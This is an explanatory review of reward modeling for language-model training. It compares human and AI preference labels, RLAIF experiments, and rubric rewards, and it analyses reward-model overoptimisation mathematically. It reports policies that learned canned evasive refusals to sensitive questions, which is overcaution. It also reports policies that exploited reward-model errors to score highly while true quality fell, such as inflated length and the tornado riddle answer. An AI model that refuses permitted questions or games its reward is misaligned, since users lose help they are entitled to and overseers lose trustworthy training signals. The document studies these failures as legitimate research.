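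### Noise and bias in human and AI labels

According to Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. There is decent evidence that AI judges are biased. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) lists studies that found they favor longer answers, answers in one position over the other, and text from their own model family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that later work traced the preference for same-family text to how familiar the text is to the judge. This matters for training because a policy built from the same base model as the judge will tend to write familiar text. The same paper cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

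Repeated sampling also suggests that an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Lee and colleagues had the judge write several explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting verdicts. Going from 4 samples to 16 changed agreement with people by at most 0.4 points. Averaging more samples should have helped if the judge's mistakes were mostly independent from one sample to the next.

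But AI labels can be noisy. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* describes AI judges as unstable and sensitive to the wording of the rubric. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, one judge agreed with people about summaries between 69.8% and 78.0% of the time, depending only on the prompt. The prompt with the most worked examples produced the lowest agreement.

The claim that people have little bias is weaker. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses, and a refusal to answer is always harmless. The labels therefore favoured evasion, and policies trained on them gave canned refusals to sensitive questions. Anthropic (2023) presents this preference for evasion as common among crowdworkers, but *Constitutional AI* (2022) suggests that the instructions were the likely cause. For that paper's evaluations, Anthropic told workers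 to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. Workers then rated the policy trained on the old labels lower as it became more evasive.

Differences between annotators can cause both noise and systematic error. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models in which an annotator of reliability a picks A with probability σ(a · (r(x, A) − r(x, B))). If A's reward is one point higher than B's, an annotator with a = 1 picks A 73% of the time, while a careless annotator with a = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, which adds noise. Annotators with different values have a different r, so a reward model trained on their pooled labels reflects whichever group labelled most. This is a systematic error if the policy is meant for a different population.

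The rule of thumb is therefore more reliable for noise than for bias. People and AI judges both take on the biases of their instructions, and rewriting the instructions can help with either. When Anthropic's policy became too accusatory, Anthropic rewrote the judge's principles to discourage overreaction, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve.

### The early comparisons of RLHF and RLAIF

The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used judges far weaker than today's leading models. Their percentages are out of date, but the experiments are still the clearest controlled comparisons of how different labels affect a policy.

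In *Constitutional AI*, people supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness (43% of the total), and a language model supplied 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the model read two responses and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. The label was the probability the model gave to each response, which worked much better than a plain win or loss. When the model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and restricting them to between 40 and 60% gave the best results. This caps the learned difference in reward between two responses at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which limits the effect of an overconfident label on the policy.

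Crowdworkers found the resulting policy significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of that gap comes from a change in instructions, because the human harmlessness labels were collected under the old instructions and the evaluators worked under the new ones. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of AI labels. With too much training, the policy trained with AI labels became harsh or added the same reassuring phrases to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

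Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used the largest PaLM 2 model as the judge and the smallest as the policy. People then compared the trained policies with the reference policy, or rated each reply as harmless or harmful. The figures in brackets are adjusted for response length.

| Outcome | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
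|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the reference policy's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful reply preferred to the reference policy's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Reply rated harmless (reference policy: 64%) | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

Neither human nor AI labels had a significant advantage on summaries or helpful dialogue, and adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve the summaries. AI labels did better on harmlessness. Length accounts for more than half of the lead on summaries, both for the policy trained on human labels and for the one trained on AI labels, which suggests that the human evaluators liked longer summaries too.

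People liked the two policies equally, even though their reward models differed in accuracy. On held-out human comparisons of helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels was right 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the model trained on human labels had learned from the same pool of annotators that supplied the test comparisons.

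The judge's agreement with people did not reliably predict the policy's quality either. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies, each on labels from a different prompt, one with 76.1% agreement and the other with 78.0%. People preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length, although its reward model was less accurate. But a policy trained on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, which agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, still beat the reference policy 68% of the time. After adjusting for length, its win rate was 59%, the same as with the largest judge. This would make sense if much of the small judge's error was random, as its strong position bias suggests.

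### Asking the judge directly

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new response and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward uses the probability P(i) that the judge gives to each rating:

s(x, y) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), for i from 1 to 10

If a judge assigns 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, its score is the weighted average, 7.4, which the program rescales to lie between −1 and 1. This average is finer-grained than a single whole-number rating.

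Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation policy directly on scores from a judge, the smallest PaLM 2 model, without a reward model. People preferred its summaries to the reference policy's 74% of the time. When the comparison was a policy trained through a reward model on the same judge's labels, people preferred the directly trained policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, direct training beat the reference policy 66% of the time, even though the judge and the reference policy were the same model. The researchers suggest that a reward model captures only part of the judge's knowledge, and that a fixed reward model goes out of date as the policy changes.

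Direct scoring requires a call to the judge for every response in training. Because the judge sees one response at a time, position bias disappears, but any bias toward long responses or familiar text goes directly into the reward.

### When imitating the judge works as well

An AI model that can judge answers can usually write them too. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compares how much a policy learns from each use of a strong model. At the time, researchers commonly trained a policy to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on comparisons labelled by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, and researchers credited the AI feedback.

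Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the GPT-3.5 answers with answers from GPT-4. Imitation alone matched or beat the two-stage recipe for every base model they tried. Adding GPT-4 feedback after imitating GPT-4 brought little or no gain. They got similar results with Claude as both teacher and judge. The test should have favoured feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training comparisons and judged the final policies.

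They explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions. The teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Comparisons between the student's own actions teach it which of them are better, but it rarely tries anything as good as the teacher's typical action, so copying the teacher gives a higher average reward. AI feedback can do better than imitation if the student already produces some responses above the teacher's level.

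The finding does not carry over to human feedback, as Sharma and colleagues warn. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. For a language model, comparing can take more compute than writing, because the model has to read both responses. Sharma and colleagues also trained policies directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so their results provide little evidence about methods that collect new labels as the policy improves.

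### A judge that was good at some tasks only

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a case where AI feedback made answers worse. They trained a policy with 13 billion parameters on labels from GPT-3.5, and people evaluated it on 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories. The evaluators preferred its answers to the original policy's in 58% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But when they judged each answer by itself, the share that was satisfactory fell from 62.92% to 58.33%.

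The judge's accuracy varied widely by task. It agreed with human labels on 78% of comparisons for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 50%. On problems with a correct answer, the judge tended to choose the more detailed and better-presented response. The policy learned to write more detailed answers, and the extra detail contained more mistakes.

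The evaluators also favored style. When they preferred the new policy's answer, typically both answers were satisfactory and the new one was more detailed. Human comparison labels might therefore have pushed the policy in a similar direction, though probably less far, since people are better at noticing wrong answers. Asking whether each answer met the request exposed the problem.

To improve the labels, Li and colleagues gave the judge the standard answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so that it could check each response's final answer instead of working out which was right. They ranked every correct response above every incorrect one. The judge compared the reasoning of correct responses only, and they did not train on pairs of incorrect responses. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice, and labelling cost only about a tenth more. With some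 extra safety training, this hybrid method raised satisfaction by 2.08 points over the original policy.

The fall amounts to only 11 of the 240 prompts and the rise to 5, so the benchmarks are firmer evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with basic AI labels but had not changed with hybrid labels. Satisfaction with the mathematics answers was 25% under every method, so better labels seem to have prevented damage more than they taught new skills. With enough training, benchmark scores fell under the hybrid method too.

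Li and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 59% of comparisons. Their reward model predicted 85% of the judge's held-out labels, but it could have predicted at most about 59% if the judge's disagreements with people had been random. Most of the disagreements must therefore have followed a pattern that the reward model could learn. This may be why their judge did harm, while Lee and colleagues' smallest judge, which agreed with people 63% of the time, was useful. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

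### How developers divide the labelling now

Since 2024, developers have extended Li and colleagues' approach of giving each labeller the part of the job it does well. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and the reward needs no preference labels. For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

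Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. An AI judge decides each c_j. If it gets a random fraction q of these decisions wrong, the expected score changes from r to (1 − 2q)r + q, as it does for comparisons, and the responses keep their order on average. But if an important criterion is missing from the rubric, even a perfect judge will reward the wrong responses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics also make training depend strongly on the quality of whatever checks the criteria.

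Much human work has moved from rating responses to writing these criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI systems, describes a project in which several hundred workers wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor, the company that hired them, says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. The report says that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without being reliable.

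Human comparisons can also train a model that writes the rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards this model when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. It also rewards rubrics that an AI judge rates as well made, but only the ranking reward is based on human choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses comparisons to train both the rubric writer and the judge that applies the rubric.

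Other systems divide the scoring itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge extracts a specific value for each criterion that a program can check and grades only the fuzzier ones. The judge learns from the median verdict of several leading models, which protects against one model's errors but not against a bias that most of them share. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with an overall score and checks written as code. It cites recent technical reports, including 2026 ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as evidence that large-scale training uses similar mixtures.

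Developers still buy human labels. Lambert reports that several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models used a mixture of AI feedback and human comparisons from the data company Scale AI. In later research on such mixtures, the best results came from sending the hardest items to people and most of the rest to an AI judge. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. Companies regard their human data as an advantage over rivals and publish little about it, so outsiders know more about the methods than about the proportions of human and AI labels.

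### How well AI judges agree with people

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. This result is weaker than it sounds and doesn't settle the choice between human and AI labels, because noise in people's own judgments limits how well any judge can agree with them.

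*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) provides a good example. Participants compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. Two people agreed 58% of the time, while the AI judge agreed with a given person 68% of the time. Suppose each person errs at random with probability h and the judge with probability q, and all errors are independent. Then

agreement between two people = (1 − h)² + h²

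agreement between judge and person = (1 − q)(1 − h) + qh

The first figure implies that h is 30%, so even a perfect judge would agree with a person only 70% of the time. If so, the AI judge was wrong on 5% of comparisons. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%, and at the lower end the judge would be wrong on 40% of comparisons. The formulas also assume that the judge and the people share no biases.

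*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) made a similar check with five experts, who relabelled a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the original labels. Agreement between judges and experts fell within the range of agreement among the experts.

Results in medicine and law are less encouraging. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and several leading models compared answers to real questions from doctors. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. Correlations with the specialists were 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and about zero for a combination of several judges. The differences between systems were also larger in the AI judges' labels than in the specialists'. Training on such labels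 would exaggerate the gaps between scores, the problem Anthropic dealt with by limiting its judge's probabilities.

In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of 50 generated appeal judgments. The AI judge and the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 on whether the appeal changed the original ruling (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A kappa of 0.45 usually counts as moderate, though the paper calls it substantial. The correlation between their assessments was 0.77 for consistency of the verdict and 0.45 for consistency with the facts.

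| Task | Agreement between AI judge and people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | over 80% for strong judges | *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* |
| Summaries | 78% | Lee and colleagues |
| Helpful dialogue | 69% | Lee and colleagues |
| Multiple choice, without the answer | 48% | Li and colleagues |
| Multiple choice, with the answer | 82% | Li and colleagues |
| Research reports | 68% | *The Alien Space of Science* |
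| Clinical answers | correlation of 0.27 to 0.47 for the better judges | *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* |
| Appeal judgments | correlation of 0.45 to 0.77, depending on the quality | *AppellateGen* |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they use different judges from different years. Lee and colleagues also counted only pairs of summaries on which the human annotator had been confident. People's reported 73 to 77% agreement on summaries includes the harder pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge did better than a person.

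### Choosing a judge and measuring its disagreement rate

An AI judge is a reasonable choice when its input contains everything it needs, for example when it compares a summary with the original post, checks a response against a written principle, or counts the items in a list. It is a poor choice when it would have to know or work out the answer itself, as with a mathematics problem or a clinical question. In such cases the developer should provide a reference answer, use an automatic check or ask an expert. People also have to set the standard, especially where they disagree about values.

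Sharma and colleagues' result suggests first training the policy on the judge's own answers if the judge can write excellent ones. AI feedback should then help most when judging is easier than answering, or when the policy already writes about as well as any available teacher. The second condition holds for the leading developers, who have no stronger model to imitate.

A model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether to use it as a judge. Before training a model on Chinese criminal sentencing, *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three legal experts rate the policy's output on 200 cases, then compared three candidate judges' ratings with theirs. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, agreed most closely with the experts. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text.

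The same kind of test works for comparisons. The pairs should come from the current policy's responses, with a separate sample for each important type of task, since an average would have hidden the 48% in Li and colleagues' study. For a disagreement rate d measured on n pairs, the margin of error is about 2√(d(1 − d)/n). At a rate of 25%, the margin is 6 percentage points with 200 pairs and just under 3 with 1,000. At least two people should label each pair independently, so that the developer can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from differences between human labelers.

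The developer also needs to check whether the judge's errors systematically favour one kind of response. For length, the developer can compare how often the judge and people choose the longer response. Random errors by the judge can only move its rate towards 50%. Suppose people choose the longer response 55% of the time and agree with each other on 75% of pairs. By the formula for agreement between two people, they would choose it about 57% of the time if they made no random errors. A judge that chooses it 66% of the time is therefore biased towards length, or towards something correlated with it. The same test works for any feature the developer can measure, such as confident wording or heavy formatting.

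To detect biases that nobody has thought to measure, the developer can compare how often the reward model correctly predicts the judge's held-out labels with how often the judge agrees with people, as in the calculation from Li and colleagues' figures. If the first rate is much higher, and noise in the human labels can't explain the gap, the judge's errors probably follow a pattern.

None of these studies establishes a disagreement rate below which an AI judge is safe to use, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments neither agreement nor reward model accuracy reliably predicted which policy people would prefer. A short trial run is therefore worth doing. In it, people should say which answers they prefer and also check whether each of the trained policy's answers is correct and does what the prompt asked. In Li and colleagues' study, choosing by preference alone would have favoured the policy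 that gave fewer satisfactory answers.

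## Setting how far the policy may move

A trial run tests a reward model at one distance from the reference policy. Training for longer, or with a smaller KL penalty coefficient β, moves the policy further away, and a reward model that improved the policy at a KL divergence of 2 nats can make it worse at 20.

### Why accuracy on old responses is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one kind, which it overrates by five points. The reference policy writes that kind once in a thousand responses. Among 1,000 held-out pairs of the reference policy's responses, about two will contain one, so the flaw can lower measured accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

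Training changes the proportions, because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(score/β). If all the responses are equally good, the overrated kind grows from 0.1% of responses to 13% at β = 1 (a KL divergence of 0.5 nats) and to 96% at β = 0.5 (6.4 nats). The average error in the scores rises from 0.005 points to 0.65 and then 4.8, although the reward model hasn't changed.

### Two bounds on the error a policy collects

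Let e be the reward model's error on a response, meaning its score minus the true reward. Let w be the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. The average error under the trained policy is a weighted average under the reference policy:

E_π(e) = E_π₀(w · e)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

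|E_π(e)| ≤ √E_π₀(e²) · √E_π₀(w²) = (root mean square error) · √(1 + χ²)

where χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this inequality to bound the error that comes from scoring a changed policy with an old reward model.

In the example, the root mean square error is 5 · √0.001, or 0.158. The factor √(1 + χ²) is 4.2 at β = 1 and 30 at β = 0.5, so the bounds are 0.66 and 4.8, compared with actual errors of 0.65 and 4.8. The bound is tight because training raises w where e is large, which is the worst case for the inequality.

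Tang and colleagues also split the factor into one part for the policy and one for the prompts. If one type of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data and 10% of real use, the prompt part is 1.35 even if the policy hasn't moved.

The second bound uses the KL divergence. For any function f of the response, the largest possible value of E_π(f) − KL(π ‖ π₀) is log E_π₀(exp(f)), which the optimal policy for the score f reaches at β = 1. Every policy therefore satisfies

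E_π(f) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀(exp(f))

Take f = t · (e − m), where m is the average error under the reference policy and t is any positive number. The error has light (*sub-Gaussian*) tails of scale σ if log E_π₀(exp(t(e − m))) is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ meet this condition exactly. Dividing by t gives

E_π(e) − m ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, so

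E_π(e) − m ≤ σ√(2 KL)

With σ = 0.5, the average error can rise by at most 1 point at 2 nats and 2 points at 8 nats. This maximum grows fastest at first, by 0.71 points over the first nat and only 0.12 over the ninth.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same inequality for the reward itself, and the same argument applies to the error. The paper also bounds both divergences for *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table uses 0.5 for both the root mean square error and σ.

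| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared bound on the error | KL bound on its rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 11.2 | 1.7 |

The KL bound looks far better, and it is realistic when the errors are well-behaved. In the earlier example of a hundred equally good responses, the top score was about 2.5 points too high, and the bound with σ = 1 is 2.7.

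But σ isn't always the standard deviation, and a developer who confuses the two will be badly wrong. In the example with the overrated responses, the standard deviation is 0.158, which would allow a rise of only 0.57 points at 6.4 nats, but the actual rise was 4.8. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 1.34, because σ has to account for the rare five-point errors. A modest sample of human judgements can estimate the root mean square error, but it may contain none of the errors that determine σ.

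When a developer does have a trustworthy σ, the bound can be used to test whether true reward has risen. The gain in true reward is the gain in learned reward minus the rise in error. If learned reward has risen by 2.5 points at 8 nats and σ is 0.5, error has risen by at most 2 points, so true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. The developer can measure the gain in learned reward, so it needs no bound. For the optimal policy, this gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that this sum, the Jeffreys divergence, fully determines the gain.

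### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound fails if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

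Such a policy gives a small probability c/t to responses whose error exceeds t. This raises the average error by roughly c or more, and it costs about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(e > t) )

nats. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy can raise the average error by more than a point by giving errors above 100 a probability of 1% instead of one in a million, at a cost of 0.08 nats. It can do the same with errors above 10,000, by raising their probability from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand, and that costs only 0.002 nats. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, getting errors above 100 on 1% of responses would cost about 50 nats.

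In the intermediate case, where the tails of the errors fall roughly exponentially (sub-gamma tails with scale s), Mroueh adds a term s · KL to the bound. If s and σ are both 0.5, the permitted rise at 8 nats is 6 points instead of 2.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference policy and would raise its average score by about 0.02 points. Both results suggest light tails, but they concern the reward models' scores rather than their errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

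Clipping the scores to a fixed range removes the infinite-reward problem as long as the true reward is bounded too, but the remaining guarantee can still be weak. If learned and true rewards both lie between −1 and 1, the error lies between −2 and 2, and the safe value of σ is 2. At half a nat, the bound is then already 2 points, the full width of the reward range. Clipping can also do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

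### The founding experiment on overoptimisation

The bounds limit the error but don't predict when true reward starts to fall. To find out, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised policies against many reward models and tracked true reward throughout. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers.

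This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

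As the policy moved, its gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here the researchers fitted the coefficients α and β to each curve, and β is no longer the weight on KL divergence. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small distances.

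One prompt in these experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 responses. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Out of 30,000, the small model's top response was about a pothole. The gold model also scored this response above the sponge, at 0.55. A gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, and these experiments cannot detect the errors it shares with the smaller models.

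OpenAI researchers had already seen the rise and fall with human judges in 2020, when they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts at a range of KL penalties. People compared the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but people liked them less as optimisation continued, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

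### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for all sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore fit the curve for a few small reward models and extrapolate to a larger one.

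More labels also helped, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

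Surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the reference policy but did not change the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, so a developer could have got the same gold score by training without it and stopping at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran most of their experiments with no penalty.

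Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit in nats set for one method doesn't work for the other. When the researchers plotted gold score against learned score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### Why true reward falls instead of levelling off

Noise alone would not produce these curves. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response rises with its score, at a rate of

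Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If the score is the sum of true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of true reward on average, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, lowering the weight on the KL penalty towards zero raises true reward without limit.

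The gold scores fell, so the errors were either heavy-tailed or related to the true reward. The second explanation seems more likely because the open models had light tails. Errors can be related to the true reward even if the reward model isn't biased towards bad responses. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality, exact for very good and very bad responses, and noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses that the noise has overrated, and selecting strongly enough for high scores brings the true reward back to the average.

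A relationship can also hold in the labelled data but stop holding as the policy changes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but the policy keeps lengthening them past the point where this helps. They attribute most of the β term to failures of this kind.

### The stopping points

True reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

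d = α/(2β)

with a true reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, and the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

with a true reward of βd.

Gao and colleagues give their coefficients only as plots, so the values of α and β here are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, with a true reward of 1.25. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a true reward of about 1.8.

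The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If the developer underestimates β by a tenth and uses 0.36, the calculated stopping point is 35 nats instead of 20. But the curve is flat near the top, so true reward at 35 nats is still 95% of the maximum.

Stopping too early also loses less true reward than stopping too late by the same factor. At x times the best d, a policy has 2x − x² of the maximum true reward for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever the coefficients. At half the best d, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, it has 75% of the maximum under the first formula and 85% under the second. At twice the best d, it has none under the first and 61% under the second.

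### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy's probabilities serve as an implicit reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods get worse at high KL divergence in much the same way.

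Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the effect of the number of labels, which the 2022 experiment had left unclear. In their model of the problem, the gain from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K is at most

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part is the KL bound again. The second part comes from counting. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy can't choose well among responses it has no information about. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further doesn't raise the ceiling on the gain, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by about 2.3 nats. With p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons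 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 10%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96% when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. All samples came from the reference policy, and they did not train a policy or collect human judgments.

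In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, true reward levels off rather than falling, because the reward model makes the best possible use of its labels. The fall in real runs must then come partly from how developers use the labels. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make a similar argument from the theory of offline reinforcement learning and attribute the fall to a KL penalty that is too weak. KL divergence averages the logarithm of w, the factor by which a response's probability has changed, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9, whereas it counts as about 1,000 in chi-squared divergence, which averages w itself.

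They propose a small change to DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty, and prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy the labelled data covers well. In the example with the overrated responses, replacing β · KL with β · χ² at β = 0.5 would let them grow from 0.1% to only 0.6%, instead of 96%. The two penalties are not equivalent at the same β, though, and a chi-squared penalty holds back rare responses just as firmly when they deserve their high scores.

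Other evidence suggests that a KL limit set for one policy may not suit another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes policies trained with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. Those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the reference policy without an immediate collapse, while one with 2.8 billion was severely overoptimised at similar distances. The two policies from 2022 peaked at nearly the same distance, but they shared a reward model and a training method.

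### Which reward errors do harm

All of this treats the error as a single quantity. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked in April 2026 which particular errors matter to policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the log-probability weight of a response y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average score. A response gains weight only if its score is above average, and it gains weight slowly if the policy rarely writes it.

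Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If a bad response scores below the policy's average, it makes little difference how far below. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect in a short run. The example of the overrated responses differs because it describes the optimal policy, which training approaches only after many steps. Best-of-n sampling also produces rare responses once n is large enough. In the proof by Shang and colleagues, the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so short runs are safer than the optimal policy for the same reward model would suggest.

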